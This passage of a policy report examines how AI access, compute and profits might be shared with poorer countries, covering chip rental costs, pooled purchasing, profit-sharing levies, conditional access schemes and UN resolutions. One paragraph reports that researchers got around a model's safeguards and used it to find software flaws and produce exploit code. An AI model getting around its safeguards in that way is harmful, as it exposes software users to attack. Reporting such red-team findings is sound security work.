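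Renting is the quickest option. A government can buy cloud time for its own use or give vouchers to researchers and companies. With infrastructure services, users control the rented machines directly, which suits a good research laboratory. With platform services, the provider also supplies ready-made tools, which suits a ministry with few engineers. Davies and Vipra, like Sastry and colleagues, are concerned that renting may strengthen the dominant cloud companies.

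A small customer may also struggle to find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search early that year for just 64 H100s or H200s, in which half the providers the firm asked had sold out. SemiAnalysis researches the chip industry and also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has some interest in describing the search as difficult. But its account is consistent with the price rises that other sources report.

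Pooled purchasing is meant to help small buyers in a market like this. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, proposed a "Gavi for AI", after the alliance that has pooled money from countries and foundations since 2000 to buy vaccines for poorer countries. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Steibel suggested copying Gavi's division of labour. One group would manage the money and account for it, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to distribute it. He said Gavi now accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year.

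Pooling their orders would give small countries more bargaining power. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies sign four- to five-year contracts for clusters that draw 50 megawatts or more, enough to power about 24,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. A country that wants 1,000 chips is a minor customer by comparison, but 24 such countries could together place an order about as large as the smallest of these contracts. They might get a place in the queue that none could get alone. A discount is less likely while richer customers want the same chips.

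The comparison with vaccines is weaker on supply, because a vaccine manufacturer can often respond to a large order by making more doses, while AI chips depend on a few factories that are already busy. A pool that bought existing capacity would therefore mostly take it from other customers. A long commitment could do more to expand supply, because cloud companies use long contracts to borrow money for new clusters. But members would still be paying for ageing chips in the fifth year, and if one dropped out, the others would have to cover its share.

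Rising prices are another risk for a pool with a fixed annual budget. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, announced plans for futures contracts based on the hourly rent of H100 and B200 chips. A pool could use these contracts to protect itself against a price rise, but they would not guarantee it any chips because they only track a price index.

### Data, skills and know-how

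Chips are of little use without people who can run them and data to train on. Dennis and colleagues consider this interdependence one of the main weaknesses of sharing resources. Well-trained engineers may also emigrate if they have no chips to work with. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, while leading companies were paying some top researchers more than $1 million a year. Training programmes therefore need to lead to jobs at home, and a public computing centre could provide some of those jobs.

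Data may give poorer countries something to bargain with. The largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, mostly from sources that leading developers can already reach, but these developers often have much less material in smaller languages. A national broadcaster, for example, may own decades of recordings in one of these languages that developers can't easily collect from the internet. One proposal is a data trust, which would license such a collection to AI developers for a share of the revenue from the models they build. Another is to publish the data for everyone, which makes it easier for local developers to build their own models. The Canadian company Cohere did this with Aya, which gathered data from dozens of under-represented languages.

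Knowledge of training methods is hard to share because companies regard the most valuable details as trade secrets, and published methods mainly help those who already have chips. Research into training with less data is more promising because the leading companies also want it, so they have less reason to oppose it.

Some countries hope to join the chip industry rather than buy from it. Manufacturing advanced chips is realistic only for places that already do similar work. Dennis and colleagues suggest that packaging and assembling chips, or building and running data centres, would be easier ways to enter the supply chain.

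### What $24 million buys

Renting 1,000 chips continuously for a year takes 8.76 million chip-hours (1,000 × 24 × 365). This would cost about $17.5 million at $2 an hour, but prices in late 2026 were higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites an index of completed H100 rentals from mid-October but does not name the index's publisher. At $2.74 an hour, the year's rental would cost about $24 million.

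The price depends heavily on the type of contract. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 starting 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The one-year contract prices in the table come from SemiAnalysis.

| Price per H100-hour | What it measures | 1,000 chips for a year |
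|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $14.9 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $20.6 million |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $24.0 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | $30.9 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand rate from October 2026 | $39.4 million |

The prices in the table measure different things, so they do not form a single price history. But the one-year contract price rose by almost 40 per cent in five months, so a ministry that requested $14.9 million in October 2025 would have been nearly $6 million short by March. Newer chips cost even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, or $83 million a year for 1,000 chips. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the rent for NVIDIA's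 Blackwell chips doubled between February and May, so a government cannot assume that waiting will make computing power cheaper.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If a country used all of it to train one model, the run would pass the EU's threshold but be only an eighth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. So $24 million would not pay for a frontier training run, but it could pay for about 26 runs the size of Covenant-72B, or for many more small projects that adapt existing models.

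The same $24 million could instead buy API access. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI, mostly for programming and financial analysis. At that price, $24 million buys 4.8 trillion tokens. If a typical question and answer together take 2,000 tokens, that is enough for 2.4 billion exchanges, or 240 a year for each of 10 million people. Cheaper models would provide more exchanges for the same money.

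The 1,000 chips could also run an open-weight model to answer questions. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the chips achieved 10 per cent of their top speed, a rough assumption for this kind of work, they would process about 22 trillion tokens a year. That is almost five times what the API budget would buy, though probably from a weaker model. This estimate assumes that people use the cluster day and night. If demand stayed below about a fifth of the cluster's capacity, the API would be cheaper even for equally good answers.

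Training people would bring slower but more lasting results. $24 million would pay for 1,200 people to take a year's course with a living allowance, assuming $20,000 each, though costs vary widely between countries. If only a fifth of them stayed in the country, as with India's AI researchers, those 240 would still be enough to run a national computing centre and staff technical teams in several ministries.

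A country with few AI engineers should probably not spend the whole amount on chips. It could spend $12 million training 600 people, $6 million renting 250 chips for them to learn and work on, and $6 million on API access for public services. After a year, it could decide whether to build something of its own, based on which services people used and whether the chips were busy.

### Access to finished systems

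API access gives a country the best models with the least preparation, but it is expensive relative to incomes in poorer countries. In early 2025, it cost about $18 to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a million tokens and write another million. Dennis and colleagues calculated that this was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

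Language can raise the real price further. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. If a language needed three times as many tokens as English, the $24 million budget would buy 800 million exchanges instead of 2.4 billion. Developers also design most leading models mainly for English speakers, so the answers in other languages may be worse. A subsidy would offset the higher price, but improving the answers would require better training data and people who can test models in the language.

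AI developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already do. These companies do this for profit, because a low price can attract customers who would otherwise buy nothing. But Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer doing so in early 2025. Some developers were reportedly losing money at their existing prices, and customers in rich countries can use software that hides their location to claim the discount. Governments could instead subsidise particular users, such as schools or health workers, though a donor government might insist that they use models from its own companies.

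A ministry can download an open-weight model without paying an access fee, adapt it to local needs, and run it on confidential records without sending them abroad. The supplier cannot withdraw the copy. The ministry still has to pay for chips and for staff to maintain the system.

In his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, distinguishes an open licence, which gives people permission to use a system, from a public good that actually benefits them. An international alliance already certifies open software and data that support development as "digital public goods", but it has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard. Part of the difficulty is deciding what has to be open, because publishing all of a medical model's training data could expose patients' records.

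Purpose-built applications may be the best value for countries that mainly want growth. A tool that identifies crop diseases or helps a nurse check symptoms does a specific task, so a government can test whether it works before paying for it on a large scale. People can also use such tools through services they already have. At the forum in June 2025, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI mentioned offering AI through WhatsApp to people with poor connections, according to Digital Watch. Donors could encourage developers to make these tools by offering prizes or an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard if someone develops it.

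Much of this spending may be redundant if markets will spread AI anyway, and there is good evidence that they will. The main chatbots were available in most countries by early 2025, and Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by June 2025, according to Lau-Schindewolf. Better algorithms can also keep lowering the price of a given capability even while chip rents rise.

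But the market has not reached everyone. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023, and one study found that 47 per cent of people in towns had access but only 12 per cent in the countryside. At the forum, an official from the UN's industrial development agency put the adoption of "AI and digital tools" in Africa at 25 per cent, but that category is so broad that the figure is a poor measure of AI adoption.

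The redundancy objection is strong against a general subsidy for chatbots, much of which would go to city residents who already use them. It is much weaker against funding for rural internet connections, smaller languages and public services that earn no profit. It also doesn't address self-determination. If American and Chinese companies supplied every country with excellent AI at low prices, the market would spread the benefits widely but leave almost everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

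### Sharing the money

The case for sharing AI's profits rests partly on the harm automation might do to poorer countries, many of which compete in world markets through low labour costs. If AI can do call-centre work for less, for example, a country that exports this work may lose income that cheap access to the same AI will not replace. Dennis and colleagues stress that economists disagree about how large these effects will be. Given that uncertainty, one advantage of tying payments to AI profits is that they would grow only if the industry did.

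Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. If companies owed 10 per cent of annual profits above a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, a company that made $1.5 trillion in a year would pay $30 billion. No company's profits are close to that threshold today, so the clause would bring poorer countries no money unless AI became far more profitable than any business so far.

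A company might agree to share profits it may never make, because the promise costs little now and improves its reputation. Owners of AI companies have little reason to share profits they already have, and shareholders could argue that directors have a legal duty not to give them away. Dennis and colleagues recommend making the promise legally binding from the start, because companies will be more tempted to break it as their profits grow.

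OpenAI's history supports caution about relying on companies to share their profits. The company initially capped investors' returns, and any profits above the cap were to go to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Anthropic's legal form lets its directors consider the public benefit as well as profit, but does not require them to distribute anything.

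Lack of incentive is a less serious problem for some of the other options. An AI company gains customers when it shares access, and a government gains influence when it subsidises its own companies' exports. Both have much less reason to share scarce chips, because sharing them could strengthen a competitor.

One or more governments could buy equity stakes in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Casey, Roy and Rockall have proposed an "AI Growth Bond" along these lines. This option doesn't depend on generosity, because the shareholder pays the market price. The shares would also provide a kind of insurance, since they would probably gain the most value if AI became powerful enough to disrupt other industries. But someone has to provide the money first, and the share price already reflects other investors' expectations for AI. If a fund invested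 $1 billion and received dividends of 1 per cent, it would have only $10 million a year to distribute unless it sold shares. A small stake would also give the fund almost no influence over the companies.

In the simplest form of levy, leading AI states would tax AI companies and spend some of the revenue on foreign aid. This would need no new institutions, but governments have been reluctant to fund aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on it. A multilateral fund could collect contributions from several governments and companies, but it would face the same reluctance.

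Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" that would not depend on foreign donors. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that charged $1 for AI use would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used it. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a company that bought AI to build another product would not pay it. Cloud companies would check how many tokens an AI developer had processed. If they couldn't verify the number from outside the model, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would examine the system itself.

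A token tax would raise money for the country where the AI is used, even if all the chips were abroad, which would help a country with no data centres. It would raise very little where few people use AI. On $24 million of taxable sales, a 10 per cent rate would bring in $2.4 million, enough to rent 100 H100s for a year. Local customers might also bear most of the tax through higher prices, in which case the country would mainly be taxing its own residents. Irwin and colleagues consider the tax easy to audit and unlikely to harm innovation, but they acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of models that users run on their own hardware. A small state might also struggle to get reliable records from a cloud company abroad, and the leading AI states could try to block the tax.

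A large transfer could be divided among states or among people. If the UN's 193 members received equal shares of the $30 billion in the Windfall Clause example, each would get about $155 million, or roughly $15,000 per person in Tuvalu and 11 cents per person in India. If the money went instead to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $43. Sending it to them directly would avoid the risk of a corrupt government keeping it, but an outside body would then be deciding how to spend money within another country.

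## Should access to AI be tied to safety commitments?

Under conditional access, a state accepts safety and security duties in exchange for chips, models or money. This would give the countries and companies that control AI another reason to share it. Supporters think it could secure cooperation from many countries that would otherwise have little reason to offer it. Critics expect powerful states to use it to impose terms on countries that have little choice but to accept.

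### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies, which control most of the chip supply chain. Most states could join if they accepted the same rules. O'Keefe is a former OpenAI employee and co-wrote the Windfall Clause.

Every member would regulate frontier AI on its territory under a common standard that covers only catastrophic risks, and would monitor large compute providers to enforce it. The members that gain most from AI would pay for programmes to spread the benefits, especially to members in the global South. All members would try to prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk systems, mainly through export controls on chips and perhaps later on cloud computing and model weights.

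A country with a few data centres and no frontier developer would pass a safety law, monitor its largest data centres and stop companies from reselling chips to non-members. In return, it could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for inference, training for its engineers, or cash. The United States would help pay for these benefits, but it would also have to regulate its own developers. That would be a large change. Tanner and colleagues report that the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 only set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models.

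A central organisation would set the standards, and experts and other members would check whether each country applied them. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe argues that safety rules, benefit-sharing and export controls support one another. Safety rules cost money and may drive developers to countries with weaker laws. Benefit-sharing compensates members for accepting the rules, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those members. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem. All states may be better off under common standards, but each may gain by ignoring them while the others comply. Making benefits depend on compliance gives each state more reason to comply.

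This is a good argument for rewarding states whose cooperation affects everyone's safety, such as those with large data centres or ports that smugglers use. It is weaker for a country with neither, which can offer little more than a law it would rarely apply. A strict exchange would therefore give the least to many of the countries with the greatest need. It might also encourage a government to start a risky AI project so that others would reward it for stopping. O'Keefe partly avoids these problems by making benefit-sharing a general duty towards members rather than a separate exchange for each country's cooperation.

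How precisely a treaty defines the benefits also matters. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would limit computing power for AI but only asks states to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally. Its benefit-sharing article specifies no amount, recipient or deadline, so a poor country could not easily show that a rich one had broken its promise.

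### Offering benefits to a rival

Strategic benefit-sharing means giving other states some of AI's gains to secure agreements that also serve the giver. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States had a dominant lead, it might share even with competitors, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

What the leading state would have to offer depends on what it wanted in return. Money or monitored access to models might persuade a small country to tighten its export controls. A rival asked to abandon its own frontier project would probably want something that changed the balance of power, such as the weights of the leading state's best model or a vote on how that state used it. Some advocates call such concessions "power-sharing" to distinguish them from ordinary aid.

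The rival would also have to believe that the leader would keep its word after pulling further ahead. The two sides could begin with small steps that either could reverse, or leave money with a third party that would pay the victim of a broken promise. But these safeguards would fail if one state became so powerful that it no longer feared any penalty.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

O'Keefe named the proposal after Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced at the UN in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to give uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. That agency became the IAEA, but the United States and other exporters mostly provided reactors and fuel through agreements with individual countries.

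The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this bargain into law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help also had to consider the needs of developing countries. In Article VI, all parties promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

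The IAEA has given many countries useful help, such as setting up radiotherapy in hospitals and controlling pests on farms. In the 1990s it helped wipe out the tsetse fly on Zanzibar's main island through the release of sterilised males. But the treaty did not oblige anyone to provide a particular reactor or sum of money. The IAEA pays for inspections mainly from compulsory contributions, while its technical assistance depends largely on voluntary ones.

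Non-nuclear states also complained that suppliers changed the terms. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive technology, even to countries that had joined the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from its main restriction on civilian nuclear trade. The nuclear powers also kept their weapons. States that had accepted inspections could reasonably say that they had met their obligations and that India had received a better deal without joining.

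O'Keefe acknowledges this disappointment and wants the countries that would receive AI benefits to help write the terms from the start. Those countries would benefit from asking for fixed amounts, dates and compulsory funding. The 2023 draft's "good-faith" clause would repeat the nuclear treaty's mistake, because it is worded much like the disarmament promise that non-nuclear states consider broken.

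### What suppliers could lose

The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. O'Keefe fears that a state could similarly join an AI agreement, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. The benefits would have to be large enough to attract members but difficult to use against the agreement.

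The danger depends on what a country receives. A shipment of 1,000 H100s would be too small to make the recipient a frontier developer, but the chips could run a stolen model that is dangerous. A supplier might therefore reasonably ask where the chips are and forbid their resale. It would also have to review any limit on shipment size as algorithms improve.

Sastry and colleagues also note that if many states had large amounts of compute, it might be harder for them to agree on responsible uses. This is possible, but keeping compute in two countries has not produced an agreement either. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a joint body that would develop or acquire advanced AI and share it. It suggests that such a body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept common rules.

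Some sharing reduces risk, even between rivals. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit because a collision could endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing AI that detects disease outbreaks or protects computer networks could have similar benefits, although tools that find software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders.

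Leading states may refuse to share even when the safety risk is small, because they want to stay ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government in July to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in AI compute. It also recommended supporting useful applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This would suit a country that wanted better software for its clinics, but not one that wanted technological self-determination.

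The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommended "using chips as leverage" in deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. Some of those deals could improve security. But an importing government has to work out whether the supplier wants it to prevent an attack, restrict a competitor or take a side in a rivalry, because only the first is clearly a safety commitment.

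### When conditions become coercion

A reasonable test of a safety condition is whether it reduces a danger created by the thing being shared. A ban on reselling chips passes because resale could put the chips beyond the supplier's control, but a promise to vote with the supplier at the UN fails. Dennis and colleagues give examples of commercial conditions that would also usually fail, such as forbidding a country to develop competing models or requiring it to use the supplier's cloud service.

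Poorer countries have faced such terms before. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism supported emission-reducing projects in developing countries, but many technology transfers under it came with restrictive intellectual property clauses. Dennis and colleagues say these clauses made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that sharing will probably reinforce existing inequalities because the United States and China would set the terms. It uses "Global Majority" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that have most of the world's people but little of its AI power. In global health, these countries have supplied genetic material for research but often haven't received the resulting products. Wiaterek and Snoeij also compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign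 aid, which governments have long used to win influence. They think sharing AI could affect the balance of power more than aid does, because middle-sized countries give plenty of aid but supply little AI, so recipients have fewer donors to choose from.

Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer that recipients find their own bargaining power. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, so it could ask for computing power and local development in return for access to its customers. Smaller countries might get better terms by negotiating as a region. Wiaterek and Snoeij present this as a direction for research, and it would help some countries more than others, because a company is more likely to compromise with India than with a country of a million people. India might also use its influence only for its own benefit.

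Even generous terms can leave a country vulnerable if the supplier can end access at any time. A ministry that builds a tax service around a foreign model may lay off staff or abandon an older system. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the supplier then withdraws the model, the country could be worse off than before it accepted the offer. The harm would increase with the programme's success.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

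On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to AI. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company that afternoon to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

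The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them to foreigners inside the United States. Because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, Americans lost access to both models too. Anthropic's older models remained available.

The government approved some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision.

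The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter had included no specific details of the security concern.

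Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments.

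Washington did make a bargain, but with an American company. Foreign customers had not broken any promise and could do nothing to restore their access. The case is therefore good evidence about revocable access but poor evidence about conditional access, in which a state knows its duties and can keep its benefits by fulfilling them. It also shows why states might doubt an American offer of conditional access. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, criticised the government for acting without published criteria or notice.

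Politicians abroad drew similar conclusions. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. A German member of the European Parliament called for Europe to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, proposals in India included a national fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and greater use of open-source and Chinese models.

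The restriction strengthened an existing movement to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The European Commission had published plans to do this nine days before the order. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries investing public money in about 135 projects to build AI under national control. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes, and recalls that foreign distrust persisted for years after the government introduced new safeguards. He expects the Anthropic order to do similar damage to American AI exports. It is too early to know whether he is right, because governments that quickly announce national AI projects may still buy American models for years.

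Days after the order, Lutnick suggested at the G7 summit that "trusted partners" could have privileged access to the latest American models, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes how this could lead to different countries receiving weaker or stronger versions of the same system. Partners would know they had a status to protect, but they would not know how to keep it unless Washington published the criteria.

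A country that relies on foreign models should plan for another interruption. If the chance of losing its main model were 10 per cent a year, the chance of losing it at least once in five years would be 41 per cent. The country could keep an older or open-weight model ready for essential services and regularly test switching to it. It could also negotiate for advance notice except in emergencies, published grounds for suspension, a right of appeal and continued access to the previous model. These terms would have helped in June, when Anthropic's older models kept working. They would be less useful against a government willing to override the contract.

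### Does the Oxford framework resolve the conflict?

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, aims to combine access and safety in one policy. It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building countries' capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety".

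Dennis and colleagues' definition does not mention safety, so sending a dangerous model abroad could count as benefit-sharing, though reckless, whereas the Oxford definition would exclude it. The change is useful because officials who plan aid and those who control exports often work separately, and the framework gives them a reason to consider both aims from the start.

For many projects the pillars do not conflict. If a donor pays to train radiographers to use a cancer-screening tool, it shares gains and builds skills without spreading a dangerous capability. The pillars conflict when the same technology would both share gains and spread such a capability. Suppose a country asks for 32,000 H100s, enough to train a very large model of its own. Sending them would serve technology transfer but may undermine non-proliferation. Even if the two governments agree that access should be safe, they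 still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should measure it.

The Anthropic case raises the same problem. Washington could defend its order as non-proliferation, India could condemn it as a denial of access, and both could cite the Oxford definition. The principle therefore settles only the easy cases. To settle harder ones, states would need an agreed list of dangerous capabilities, testers whom both sides trusted, and a rule about what happens to access while they disagree. That rule is especially important to recipients, because a supplier that can suspend access in the meantime has little reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

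### Which options need conditions?

The table sorts some of the main options by how much danger they pose to others and by what a country would keep if the supplier withdrew. The judgements assume that the supplier and recipient are not at war and that ordinary laws on privacy, fraud and product safety still apply.

| Option | Main security danger | What the recipient keeps | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
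| Electricity, internet connections and training | Very small | Equipment and skills | None needed |
| Tools for a specific task, such as identifying crop diseases | Usually small | The tool, if it runs locally | None needed |
| Money for public services | Small, since export controls still cover chips | Whatever the money bought | None needed beyond honest accounting |
| About 1,000 H100s | Resale, or use with a dangerous model | Working chips for several years | Plausible: location reports and a ban on resale |
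| API access to a model with advanced cyber skills | Misuse by customers | Nothing | Plausible: customer checks and monitoring |
| About 32,000 H100s | A new frontier developer outside common rules | Working chips for several years | Disputed |
| Weights of a model with dangerous capabilities | Copying that nobody can reverse | A permanent copy | Disputed |

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which they consider promising and low-risk. Donors could fund these without waiting for a treaty. Making a rural internet connection conditional on AI inspections would delay the connection without making frontier AI safer.

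Conditions on moderate numbers of chips and on access to powerful models make sense if they address a specific danger and also bind the supplier. A country that reports where its chips are should receive spare parts and software updates on time. If a country follows the rules for using an API, the supplier should have to explain any suspension of access.

The last two rows are harder because the parties disagree about more than the conditions. A state that wants its own frontier developer may see any veto as a violation of its sovereignty, while a supplier may consider the risk too great even with inspectors on site. Conditions on model weights are also hard to enforce once the weights have been delivered.

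## What have states asked for and agreed at the United Nations?

States have agreed several times at the UN that the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to develop, use and govern AI, should narrow. They have not settled who should pay for this or what anyone should hand over, and they have not agreed to exchange access to AI for safety commitments. The General Assembly adopted its four main texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, each without a vote. None obliges a government to share anything, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, except on matters such as the UN's own budget.

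### Four texts in seventeen months

The United States sponsored the first text, resolution 78/265, in March 2024, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. They resolved to bridge AI divides and called for help for developing countries, including transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Under this standard UN wording, a supplier could refuse, charge the full price or attach conditions, such as a ban on reselling chips or a requirement to use the supplier's cloud service.

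China sponsored a second resolution, 78/311, in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It dealt with capacity-building and called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China considers American chip controls discriminatory, so its diplomats can cite this phrase when they object to the controls. The United States could still support the resolution because it does not mention export controls and is not legally binding.

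The most concrete proposal on compute came from the Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI, not from governments. In September 2024 it recommended a Global Fund for AI, to which governments and companies could contribute money or resources in kind, such as machine time from a cloud company. The fund would provide shared computing power for developers in countries that had too little, along with data and testing tools.

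In the Global Digital Compact later that month, governments promised to promote partnerships that would increase access to open models, training data and compute, but they did not create the fund. They asked Secretary-General António Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisory body's proposal into account. No state would be required to contribute. Guterres reported on the options in 2025.

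Resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, followed on 26 August 2025. The programme for the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*, a session of the Dialogue, quotes the resolution as saying that states wanted to "facilitate access to AI applications" and to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". "Access" here applies only to finished products. Building "capacity" in computing could mean providing a new cluster or teaching people to use someone else's, so both a ministry that wants chips and a donor that would rather pay for training can cite the phrase.

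| Text | Compute | Technology transfer | Funding | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (US-led, March 2024) | No specific commitment | On mutually agreed terms | Encouragement, with no amount | Recommendation |
| Resolution 78/311 (China-led, July 2024) | No specific commitment | On mutually agreed terms | Encouragement, with no amount | Recommendation |
| Advisory body's report (September 2024) | Shared computing for training and adapting models | Access to models, data and tools | A global fund | Expert advice |
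| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Partnerships to increase access | On mutually agreed terms | A request for voluntary options | Political commitment |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Capacity in high-performance computing | Open software, data and models as a theme for discussion | No fund | Recommendation to states, though it created two UN bodies |

### A fund without money

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres gave a target of $3 billion for the fund. According to the United Nations transcript, the acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, told the Dialogue in July that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The target is less than half a per cent of that. If the 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance shared the $3 billion equally, each would get about $25 million,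 enough to rent 1,000 H100s for roughly a year at October 2026 prices. That would make a real difference to a country with no cluster, but renting the chips for another year would require new funding.

The fund did not yet exist when the Dialogue met. Guterres told the opening plenary that he would "shortly submit" his recommendations for a fund to build "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", according to the automatic transcript of the session, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, called the fund "proposed" in its statement. Neither Guterres nor the South Centre mentioned a pledge from any donor. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to do most of the fundraising.

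The UN has made more progress with a network of training and research centres. Guterres told the Dialogue that more than 20 states had nominated centres to the network. China is among the contributors, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Nominating a centre requires little from a government, and a centre can share knowledge without owning many chips, so the network could start well before the fund. However, it cannot replace a budget for computing power.

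The UN system already offers a lot of help with AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked UN agencies to map their work on AI capacity-building and report any gaps to the Dialogue. UNESCO's representative presented the results on the second day, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The agencies counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87, or 14 per cent, involved more than one body. AI tools and research products appeared about 500 times each, while training and reports on outcomes appeared only 152 times.

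These numbers are a poor measure of how much help countries receive. A short workshop and a five-year programme could each count as one initiative, and the total does not show how much anyone spent. The low number of joint projects is more informative, because a small ministry may have to approach several agencies that do not coordinate their offers. The UN does list these offers on one website, with a page for training and fellowships.

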